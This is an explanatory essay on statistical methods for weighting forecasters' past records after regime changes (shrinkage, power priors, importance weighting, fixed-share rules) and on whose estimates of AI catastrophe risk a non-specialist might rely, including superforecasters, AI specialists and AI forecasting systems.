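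### Shrinkage

The simplest method, shrinkage, moves an old score towards the group's average. With scores measured in standard deviations above or below that average, the formula is:

expected new score = reliability × correlation of skill between regimes × old score

Multiplying a forecaster's lead by reliability removes the part that was probably luck, and multiplying it by the correlation between skill in the old regime and skill in the new one removes the part that came from abilities the new regime doesn't reward. For reliability we can use 0.70, the average season-to-season correlation that Karvetski and colleagues found. A forecaster who was 2 standard deviations above average should then score 0.70 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above average in another season of the same regime. If the correlation between regimes is 0.5, she should score 0.70 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.7 standard deviations above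 average in the new one.

Her actual score could be quite different. If scores follow a bell curve, she has about a 2.5% chance of finishing below average in the same regime and a 23% chance in the new one.

Reliability also falls quickly as records get shorter. For *n* independent questions, it is *ns* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*), where *s* is the share of variation on a single question that reflects lasting skill. If *s* is 2.5%, reliability is 0.20 for ten questions and 0.025 for one, so a single famous prediction should get almost no weight. Someone who scored 2 standard deviations above average on ten questions should therefore score only about 0.2 above average on ten questions from the new regime.

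Discounting for luck twice is an easy mistake. The formula uses the correlation between people's true skill in the two regimes. If researchers instead correlate actual scores from before and after a break, luck has already lowered the correlation, in this example to 0.35. Multiplying by 0.70 again would cut the forecaster's expected score from 0.7 to 0.49.

Shrinkage treats everyone with the same score alike, so it fails when they earned their scores in different ways. Suppose one forecaster finished 2 standard deviations ahead through careful research, and another did so by always expecting slow change in a slow period. After the regime changes, the first might still score 1.4 and the second might fall to 0. The formula gives 0.7 for both, which is right on average but wrong for each of them. We would have to read their reasons to tell them apart.

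### Power priors

Suppose a forecaster beat the crowd on 80 of 100 old questions but on only four of ten new ones. With a power prior, we can count each old question as a fraction of a new one. Ibrahim and Chen (2000) proposed this method in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* for cases such as clinical trials.

The method uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results for each possible value of the forecaster's true win rate, *p*. For the old questions, this is proportional to *p*⁸⁰(1 − *p*)²⁰. We raise that likelihood to a power *a* between 0 and 1, then multiply it by the likelihood of the new results. This multiplies the old wins and losses by *a*, so the estimated win rate is (80*a* + 4) / (100*a* + 10).

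| Power | The old record counts as | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 wins in 100 | 84/110 = 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 16 wins in 20 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| 0 | Nothing | 4/10 = 0.40 |

The choice of power decides whether she looks much better than the crowd or somewhat worse. Analysts often just try several values. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the power that gives the best expected log score on the new data:

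best power = *d* / (2*ND* + *d*)

*N* is the number of old observations, and *d* is the number of unknown quantities, here one. *D* measures how much has changed, as the average log score per question that someone would lose by predicting the old results with the new win rate. If the true rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, *D* is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.092. The best power for 100 old questions is then 1 / (2 × 100 × 0.092 + 1), or about 0.05, so the whole record is worth about five new questions.

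| True win rate now (80% before) | Best power for 100 old questions | What 100 old questions are worth | What 1,000 old questions are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.42 | 42 new questions | 67 new questions |
| 70% | 0.16 | 16 | 19 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |

An old record, however long, is worth at most *d* / (2*D*) new questions. After a large change, someone with 1,000 old questions therefore deserves hardly more trust than someone with 100. The power of 0.2 in the first table would be right if the forecaster's true win rate had fallen to about 71%. These figures are approximate, but when Reznik calculated the best power exactly for several yes-or-no examples, the formula's results were within about 11% of the exact values.

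Trusting an old record too much can do far more harm than trusting it too little. In one of Reznik's examples, the success rate was 30% in 1,000 old observations and 50% in 4,096 new ones. Counting the old data in full lost 67.4 points of log score over the new data. Using the best power lost 3.2 points, and ignoring the old data would have lost roughly four.

Reznik argues that an estimate of *D* that is correct to within a factor of ten is good enough to choose the power, but that is too generous when the power ends up too high. When *d* is one, the paper's formula gives an extra loss of 0.7 points for a power ten times too low and 3.3 points for a power ten times too high. Someone who is unsure how much has changed should therefore choose a power on the low side.

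Reznik finds that giving the whole record a reduced weight works better than counting a few old questions in full and discarding the rest, by up to half a point of log score in this example. With only a few questions, luck has a larger effect on the score, and the discarded questions would have helped to average it out.

We could also estimate the power from the new results, but those results reveal conflict with the old record much better than agreement with it. If we start with no opinion about her win rate, four wins in ten are about ten times as probable at a power of 0 as at a power of 1. If she had won eight of the ten, exactly matching her old record, the result would be only three times as probable at a power of 1 as at 0, and 4% more probable at 1 than at 0.5. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that this imbalance remains in large samples, where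 the estimated power approaches 0 if the old and new data conflict but does not approach 1 if they agree.

*ANPP* (2024), a paper on combining several old clinical trials, notes that any discrepancy, however small, eventually drives the estimated power to zero. Reznik considers this less alarming than it sounds, because a tiny fraction of an enormous record can still carry as much information as several new questions. However, the old data don't get full weight even when the data agree, which is a real loss.

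Power priors fail when the old questions were not independent, because most of the 80 wins may then have come from one correct guess about a trend. They also discount every old question equally, although some may be much more relevant than others.

### Importance weighting

Suppose a forecaster won 72 of her 80 old questions about politics and 8 of her 20 about technology. If the new questions are mostly about technology, we should expect her win rate to fall even if her ability on each subject is unchanged.

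Shimodaira worked out how to correct for this kind of change in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Statisticians call it covariate shift: the mix of cases changes, but the relation between a type of case and its outcome stays the same. The correction is to weight each past question by how common its type is now, relative to how common it was:

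weight = share of this type among the new questions / share among the old questions

If 90% of the new questions are about technology, each old technology question gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and each old politics question gets 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. The forecaster's weighted win rate is (72 × 0.125 + 8 × 4.5) / (80 × 0.125 + 20 × 4.5), or 45%. That is close to the four out of ten she won, so we don't need to assume her skill declined.

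Reweighting makes the estimate noisier, because it now depends mostly on 20 questions. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 25, so the record has lost three-quarters of its precision. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a compromise that Shimodaira also proposed, which is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1.

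| Power applied to the weights | Estimated win rate | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 80% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50 |
| 1 (full correction) | 45% | 25 |

When similar questions are rare, the method becomes almost useless. If only one of the 100 old questions had been about technology, that question would get a weight of 90, and the effective sample size would be 1.2. Her estimated win rate would depend almost entirely on that one answer. *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites earlier findings that weighting can reduce bias but greatly increase variance, and that predictions become unreliable when some weights are very large.

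The method fails if no old question resembles the new ones, because the formula then divides by zero. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states the formal condition that every kind of case in the target must be possible in the past data. Forecasts of AI catastrophe don't meet this condition. Nobody has a scored record on whether AI systems that can do most human work will escape control, so there are no relevant past forecasts to give more weight to.

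Matching past questions to the target question on fewer features produces more matches. Suppose a quarter of past questions match the target in subject, and the same is true of horizon, period and kind of outcome. If these features are independent, only one question in 256 matches on all four, so a record of 100 questions will probably contain none. Matching on subject alone leaves about 25. But that assumes the other three features don't affect who forecasts well, which is what people disagree about when they compare forecasters of AI risk.

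Importance weighting also can't correct for a structural break within a subject. If forecasting AI in 2026 takes different skills from forecasting technology in 2014, giving the 2014 questions more weight makes the estimate worse.

### How far back to go

A simpler approach is to count recent questions in full and ignore everything older. The difficulty is choosing the cutoff. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that it is often worth keeping some data from before a break. The older data add bias, because they come from a regime that has ended, but they also reduce noise.

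For a forecaster's average score, the trade-off is:

expected squared error = (share of old questions × change in true average)² + variance of luck / number of questions

Suppose luck on a single question has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster has answered 100 questions from before a break and ten from after it. The table gives the expected squared error of an estimate of her average after the break.

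| Fall in her true average | Ten new questions only | All 110 questions | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.017 | All 110 (0.017) |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.083 | The new ones and 12 old ones (0.072) |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.216 | The new ones and two or three old ones (0.090) |

A fall of 0.3 is large for a forecaster. If lasting skill accounts for 2.5% of the variation on single questions, a drop in skill from 2 standard deviations above average to average would lower her true score by about 0.32. Even then, using all 110 questions would give a slightly better estimate of her new average than using only the ten new ones, because ten questions are so noisy.

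Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are most useful when the break is small, when there are few new observations, and when outcomes have become noisier since the break. If the old period was noisier, or the break was very large, it may be best to drop the old data entirely.

Applying these results exactly requires knowing when the break happened and how large it was. In the researchers' simulations, statistical tests were poor at dating breaks. When a small break came after 25 of 100 observations, the average estimate was 16, and when a large one came after 75, it was 62. Because of errors like these, a method that tried to find the ideal balance between bias and noise generally did slightly worse than dropping everything before the estimated break.

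For small breaks, averaging the results from many windows worked better than choosing a date. Suppose the forecaster averaged 0.3 on the 100 old questions and 0 on the ten new ones. Her average is 0 over the last ten questions, 0.15 over the last 20, 0.25 over the last 60 and 0.27 over all 110. The mean of these four averages is 0.17. Recent questions get the most weight because they are in every window. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) reports that if conditions change often and by small amounts, the best weights decrease steadily with age in much the same way.

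*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) tests whether a longer window of past data gives a noticeably different estimate from a shorter one. In its example, the average shifts halfway through 500 observations, so the average of all 500 differs from the average of the latest 250 by half the size of the shift. If the square of that difference exceeds a threshold for noise, the analyst uses only the latest 250. If a forecaster had answered only ten questions in the new regime, noise would hide all but very large changes.

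Short windows can also leave out conditions that matter. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* points out that the short windows forecasters used in the financial crisis contained none of the turbulence of earlier decades. Similarly, a window that starts with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 covers mostly rapid progress, so it can't reveal the errors of a forecaster who always expects rapid progress. The paper concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose a window.

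### The fixed-share rule

Shrinkage, power priors and windows are most useful when one break has already happened. If more breaks are likely, a rule that keeps adjusting makes sense.

Plain Bayesian updating adjusts slowly after a long calm period. It multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose an established forecaster has a weight of 99.9% and a newcomer has 0.1%. The regime then changes, and the newcomer gives each actual outcome 2.5 times the probability that the established forecaster does. The odds against the newcomer start at 999 to one, and after seven questions the evidence in their favour is only 2.5⁷, or 610 to one. The newcomer takes the lead after the eighth question, when the evidence reaches 2.5⁸, or 1,526 to one.

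The fixed-share rule, which comes from Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, prevents anyone's weight from becoming negligible. After each update, every forecaster passes a small share of weight, α, to the others. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) gives a version that divides each forecaster's share equally among the rest. For two forecasters it comes to:

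new weight = (1 − α) × own weight + α × the other's weight

With a 5% share, applied before each question, the newcomer's weight rises to 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 99.9% = 5.09%. The first outcome then raises it to 5.09 × 2.5 / (5.09 × 2.5 + 94.91), or 11.8%. The newcomer takes the lead after three questions.

| Question | Plain updating: newcomer's weight afterwards | Fixed share: weight before the outcome | Fixed share: weight afterwards |
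|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 5.1% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 0.62% | 15.6% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 33.5% | 55.7% |
| 7 | 37.9% | 88.3% | 95.0% |
| 8 | 60.4% | 90.5% | 96.0% |

The number of questions the newcomer needs depends slightly on the details of the rule. If the first sharing came after the first question, the newcomer would need four. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) uses a version in which forecasters get back part of what they give up. With two forecasters, only half of the 5% goes to the other forecaster, and the newcomer again needs four questions.

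Herbster and Warmuth compared their methods with an ideal judge who knows in hindsight which forecaster was best in each period. The methods' extra loss relative to that judge depends mainly on how many times the best forecaster changes. For scores between 0 and 1, such as Brier scores, they found a version whose extra loss doesn't depend on the sequence's length. The guarantee doesn't require a theory of why the best forecaster changes, but it is useful only if changes are fairly rare.

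The rule lowers the score in calm periods. Even if every outcome favoured the established forecaster by 2.5 to one forever, the newcomer would keep a weight of about 8% before each question. Combining the two forecasts with those weights loses about 0.05 points of log score per question, compared with using the established forecaster alone. Over the first eight questions after the break, the rule scores about 3.6 points better in total than plain updating. It therefore improves the overall score if such a break comes at least once every 70 questions or so.

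The right share depends on how often breaks happen, which is hard to know in advance. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) describes the two extremes. A share of zero gives plain Bayesian updating, and a share of 100% gives weights that never respond to results.

The fixed-share rule works poorly for forecasts of catastrophe because it needs frequent outcomes. If the questions can't distinguish between the two forecasters, their weights still drift towards equality. After ten such questions, the newcomer's weight would have risen from 0.1% to 33%. That might be reasonable if the regime could have changed at any time, but the increase comes from the assumption that regime changes are common, not from new evidence.

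The rule also overreacts when outcomes depend on each other, as many surprises in AI forecasting have done. Three such questions may together favour the newcomer by little more than 2.5 to 1, but the rule would still put the newcomer ahead.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A plain average of forecasts is often at least as accurate as an average weighted by skill. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights that reflect skill ought to improve the combined forecast. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites a 2004 study by Stock and Watson in which the best weighting schemes often responded little or not at all to past results.

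The usual explanation is that estimated weights contain errors. Suppose two forecasters make independent, unbiased errors, with a variance of 1 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The best weight for the first is 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 60%, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.6² × 1 + 0.4² × 1.5 = 0.600. Equal weights give 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 1.5 = 0.625. Knowing both variances exactly therefore lowers the combined error variance by only 4%, even though one forecaster's variance is 50% larger than the other's.

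An estimated weight will miss 60% by some amount, and each miss raises the error variance by 2.5 times the square of that amount. Here is roughly what to expect when the weights come from the two forecasters' past errors:

| Weights | Typical error in the weight | Error variance of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 10 questions | 15 percentage points | 0.66 |
| Estimated from 23 questions | 10 | 0.625 |
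| Estimated from 100 questions | 5 | 0.606 |
| Equal | 10 | 0.625 |
| Best possible | 0 | 0.600 |

Estimated weights need about 23 independent questions just to do as well as equal weights. If the second forecaster's error variance were only 10% larger, they would need more than 400. Even the XPT's 38 answered questions may be too few, since some depended on the same surprises. With more than two forecasters, there are more weights to estimate from the same questions.

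Research on the puzzle supports this account. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that Smith and Wallis showed that an estimated weight is often further from the best weight than an equal weight is. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of work, cites Elliott's result that the possible gain is often too small to offset the estimation error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different to produce a meaningful difference in accuracy. After a structural break, even a perfectly estimated weight may be out of date.

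Some evidence does favor selecting forecasters by past accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues took the first 30 forecasts on each question in the geopolitical tournament and kept only the ten or 20 from the people with the best records in the previous season. This produced some of the clearest improvements over using all 30. The gains were easier to find for the mean than for the median, which already limits the influence of very poor forecasts. The method needs only a rough ranking, so it avoids most of the error in estimating exact weights. But the records were a year old at most and came from the same tournament, so the result doesn't show that selection would work when the records come from a different regime.

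Equal weights still require judgement, because somebody has to choose the group. In the XPT, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among specialists. If 70% of a group gave the superforecasters' figure and 30% gave the specialists', the plain average would be 1.2%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 2.2%.

### The missing input

All of these methods depend on how well skill in one regime predicts skill in the next. Shrinkage requires the correlation between the two, a power prior requires the size of the change, and importance weighting assumes that skill on each type of question has stayed the same. Reznik acknowledges that the power formula takes the size of the change as an input rather than learning it from the data.

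That input could come from earlier changes of regime. Reznik suggests estimating it from the differences between several old datasets, and *ANPP* describes Chen and Ibrahim's 2006 method for deriving a guide value for the power from the variation between studies. For forecasters, this would mean scoring the same people through several regime changes. The closest substitute for those scores is in economics, where Rich and Tracy found that rankings had a correlation of about 0.65 for moderately different conditions and −0.17 for extreme ones. Those figures are a weak guide to AI, but if they applied, a forecaster 2 standard deviations above average in the old regime should score between 0.9 and −0.2 in the new one.

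Even with suitable data on AI forecasters, the estimate would be rough. Suppose researchers scored 50 people before and after a break and found a correlation of 0.35 between their scores. If the scores had a reliability of 0.70, correcting for luck would put the correlation in true skill at about 0.5, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Scoring all 339 of LEAP's specialists in both periods would narrow the range to about 0.4 to 0.6. That would still describe only one break, and a correlation measured across the arrival of reasoning models might not hold when AI systems begin to do most AI research.

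## Whose judgement of AI risk should a non-specialist rely on?

A reader who can't assess the arguments about AI risk herself has to decide whose estimate to use, though nobody has measured how well forecasting skill carries over to predicting an AI catastrophe. The usual candidates are superforecasters and AI specialists. Some people advise ignoring all such estimates. By 2026, AI systems had become good enough at forecasting that she could also ask one.

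### Superforecasters

Superforecasters earned their reputation by answering questions that other people chose and scored, which few AI specialists have done. They also have less at stake than the specialists. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who believe the same. They add that giving a high estimate of the risk has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. They distrust all such estimates, but would use the superforecasters' if they had to use any.

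They base this preference partly on research that they think shows trained forecasters beating specialists, but that research is thin. Technicalities and colleagues accept that teams of top forecasters do better than large crowds and simple statistical rules, but found much less evidence that they do better than specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that forecasters and specialists in the XPT were about equally accurate overall.

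Forecasters with good records can also disagree about AI risk. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed* notes that the Metaculus crowd has a good record too, and thinks its forecasts imply faster AI progress and more risk than the superforecasters expect. The commenter admits that the crowd's forecasts are inconsistent, since it gave human extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance while its answers to related questions implied a higher risk. The 1% figure was low partly because it still included forecasts from as early as 2018.

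Defenders of superforecasters also argue that AI risk is too broad for any specialist. An estimate depends on what AI systems will be able to do, how fast companies and governments adopt them, and how regulators respond. Nobody has a proven record on all three, and an AI researcher may be an amateur on two of them. This is a good argument against treating specialists as authorities on the whole question, but it applies to superforecasters too. Their experience with elections, wars and economic policy is probably most useful for predicting how governments will respond.

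The long horizon is another reason for doubt. A commenter on *Are very low P(doom) estimates epistemically justifiable* accepts that superforecasters may do well on short questions partly by ignoring rare upheavals, which would hurt them over several decades. The commenter still gives their long-range forecasts some weight, because ignoring them would imply that practice makes people worse at such questions. That doesn't quite follow, because practice might just stop helping at long range, in which case superforecasters' estimates for 2100 would deserve the same weight as those of other thoughtful people.

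### Specialists with good records on AI

Some people who work on AI risk argue that superforecasters' views on the subject should hardly change anyone's mind. One version of the argument gives four good reasons to defer to somebody:

- They have a good record on exactly the subject in question. People who are reliable in their own field often have wild opinions about others.
- Their field selects strongly for being right. Mathematicians can check each other's proofs, so those who are often wrong don't get far. This reason is much weaker in philosophy or sociology, where claims are harder to check.
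- They regularly give you arguments that you can follow and find sound.
- They are much more intelligent than you and probably honest. Even this has limits, since many of the cleverest people a few centuries ago were superstitious.

On this view, superforecasters fail all four tests on AI. They have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Selection is also fairly weak, since someone can become a superforecaster after about 100 good forecasts on a public site. One forecaster guesses that 30–60% of full-time AI safety staff could qualify if they put in the time.

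Critics say superforecasters' arguments lean too heavily on how rarely new technology has caused extinction. A former Metaculus employee says that many professional forecasters knew almost nothing about the case for AI being transformative or dangerous, and weren't interested in learning. That may be true of many of them, but it can't explain all the low estimates, because the sceptics in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues learned the other side's arguments well and still hardly changed their estimates. Good Judgment has also published 17 superforecasters' reviews of a long report on AI takeover by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, so readers can judge how well those forecasters understood it.

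Specialists in AI risk do nearly as badly on the four tests. If a track record counts only for the exact subject it covers, a record on benchmarks qualifies someone only to forecast benchmarks, and nobody is qualified to forecast an AI catastrophe. The field also can't select for people who are right about catastrophe, because there has been no AI catastrophe to test their forecasts against. Specialists may well give better arguments, but a non-specialist often can't tell whether they do.

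Choosing people purely by their record on AI progress would also mean deferring to the leaders of AI companies, even though they have the largest commercial interest in what the reader believes. Todd found that these leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

A more moderate reply is to start from the superforecasters' estimate and adjust it for their misses. The person who proposed this agreed that people such as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Wildeford have the better record, but asked which kinds of questions they had done better on and whether those questions are relevant to catastrophe. The size of the adjustment depends on the answers. If skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over only weakly to forecasting catastrophe, even an excellent record on benchmarks should barely change a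 reader's estimate.

The same person thought that forecasts of AI companies' revenue were more relevant to risk than forecasts of benchmark scores. The specialists have no proven advantage in forecasting revenue. The AI Digest respondents, most of whom had some experience in AI, underestimated it by nearly half, and there seems to be no comparable set of revenue forecasts by superforecasters.

Defenders of superforecasters also accuse the specialists of circular reasoning, because the specialists start from their own idea of how to reason well about AI and then treat the superforecasters' disagreement with it as a sign of bad reasoning. The specialists answer that anyone judging an argument has to use their own judgement. They add that the real dispute is whether AI is more like earlier technologies or the arrival of a cleverer species.

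That is a fair answer from someone who can assess the comparison, but it doesn't help a non-specialist, who wanted to defer because she couldn't assess it.

Counting how many specialists agree isn't enough, because specialists defer to one another. At least one well-known AI forecaster defers heavily on timelines to a few engineers with more hands-on experience. A reader who counts the forecaster and the engineers separately has partly counted the same opinion twice. Some people therefore want everyone to argue only from their own understanding. A compromise is to argue that way but take other people's views into account when deciding how to act.

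Warren Hatch of Good Judgment thinks people don't have to choose between superforecasters and experts, and that using both gives the best results. But part of the disagreement in the 2023 study was about whether AI systems would have goals that led them to kill everyone, and neither group has a track record on that question. So it would not be enough to have specialists forecast what AI will be able to do and superforecasters forecast how governments will react.

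### One person's old predictions

In June 2022 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel used old predictions to judge one very influential person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and popularise the idea that AI could destroy humanity, and Yudkowsky had begun to write that this was virtually certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give his estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is clever and has thought about AI risk for a long time. His examples included these:

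- By 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet. His guess for its arrival was "no later than 2010".
- In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with a few new insights and little computing power to build an AI that would then improve itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week.

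Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence. The first two predictions were clearly wrong. The third had no deadline, but AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson emphasised.

The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky made the two clearest misses within about two years of each other, more than two decades before Garfinkel wrote. Both came from a belief that technology was about to transform the world, so they are closer to one mistake than two. The misses were also selected, which makes them as hard to interpret as a selection of successes would be. Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and expected a complete list to look better. He later explained that he had formed his impression from old papers and mailing lists, then used the first examples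 that came to mind. He also thought he should have either defended his claim about deference more fully or dropped it.

One critic compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction to a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people of that age found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent the disaster they have predicted. He also thought the prediction was relevant because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one about AI. That seems right, though it is only one prediction.

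Another critic objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided big claims. By this argument, Yudkowsky deserves unusual deference about which ideas to take seriously, and it counts for more than a few old mistakes that so many people later moved towards his views. Garfinkel answered that having important ideas is different from putting accurate probabilities on them. The first person to take a theory seriously may be too attached to it, and may have been early only because of overconfidence. By 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

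The critic also pointed out that some forecasters publish the conclusions they reach from their own reasoning, while others first adjust theirs towards what everyone else thinks. The first kind will be badly wrong more often. If readers therefore trust only the second kind, they will be relying on people who already defer to others' views.

Readers could instead keep listening to a bold thinker and correct for the overconfidence. A forecast of 99% means odds of 99 to one. Taking the square root of the odds gives about ten to one, or 91%, and taking the fourth root gives about three to one, or 76%. Readers would have to guess which correction is right, because two old misses aren't enough to determine it.

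### Should anyone's number count?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of extinction risk from AI. They describe three ways to justify a probability:

- A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do with accidents.
- A forecaster can use a reliable theory. For asteroids, scientists combine theory with counting. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe.
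- A forecaster can rely on personal judgement, and ask people to trust it because of a good record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the first two are impossible for AI. We can learn almost nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or past accidents about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the XPT, a quarter of AI specialists put the risk of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

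Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good track record can make estimates of AI risk credible. If someone who is excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, they argue, we wouldn't believe it. They also argue that a track record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One forecaster reports them all exactly, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster had the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

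Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores on ordinary events would be identical and cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough with either score, or roughly 1,000 if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%. So it is possible to test whether forecasters exaggerate small risks, but the test would need far more questions about rare events than tournaments usually ask. Even then, a good record on a thousand unlikely events, such as coups and dam failures, might not carry over to AI.

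Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%. The best number to report under a proper scoring rule is the average, about 1%, which is a hundred times the lower figure. But 1% is also the right number for calculating expected harm, so this is a weak objection for someone deciding how much to spend on precautions.

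The main reply to their argument is that a government still has to decide what to do, even if it refuses to use a probability. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, each of which would do $100 trillion of damage. Counting only those costs and benefits, the rule is worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule on those grounds is acting as if the chance is lower, even if it never names a number.

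A reader needs to choose between forecasters only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The XPT medians for superforecasters and specialists, 0.38% and 3%, are both above 0.1%, so both would support the $10 billion rule. If the rule cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and only the specialists' median would support the rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that good policies should also work if the risk is high.

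Their best answer to these replies is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept, and a forecaster's unexplained guess is not one. This is a strong point about laws, but it doesn't apply to choosing a career or deciding where to donate. They accept that forecasts of AI risk may help companies and other private decision-makers, and that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence about future milestones.

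Another commenter on the essay pointed out that anyone's estimate of a risk may depend on what they expect people to do about it. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to divert it, so a forecast that allowed for this would give a lower chance of disaster. That lower forecast wouldn't mean that nobody needs to divert the asteroid. Similarly, a low estimate of AI risk may assume that companies and governments will take precautions, and a reader should check whether it does before using it as an argument against them.

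### AI systems

AI forecasters are far cheaper than human ones. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes paying $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. The institute considered the overall results more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead.

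The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays the same. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are essential to their usual method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

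Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains how the benchmark compares forecasts made two years apart. For market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024. On the 57 of their market questions that now have answers, they beat the market by 0.0173, scoring 0.0830 to its 0.1003. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220, but on different questions.

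This comparison is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat both times. If traders now use AI forecasts, prices may be more accurate than in 2024, and Cassi's lead over the market would be more impressive than it looks. If prices on recent questions were easier to improve on, its lead would be less impressive. The published scores can also mislead because they depend on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 (higher is better), although their forecasts had not changed.

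Good Judgment also suspects some AI systems of copying market prices. When the institute showed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Dominus compared the scores of the benchmark's own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. They typically scored about 68 with it and 51.5 without it. Repeating the price would have scored about 71, and always answering 50% would have scored 50. The best systems do much more research than these basic models, so they probably depend less on the price. But on questions such as AI catastrophe, which have no reliable market price, a model might instead repeat an estimate it had read, such as the XPT's median, and a reader could mistake this for independent support.

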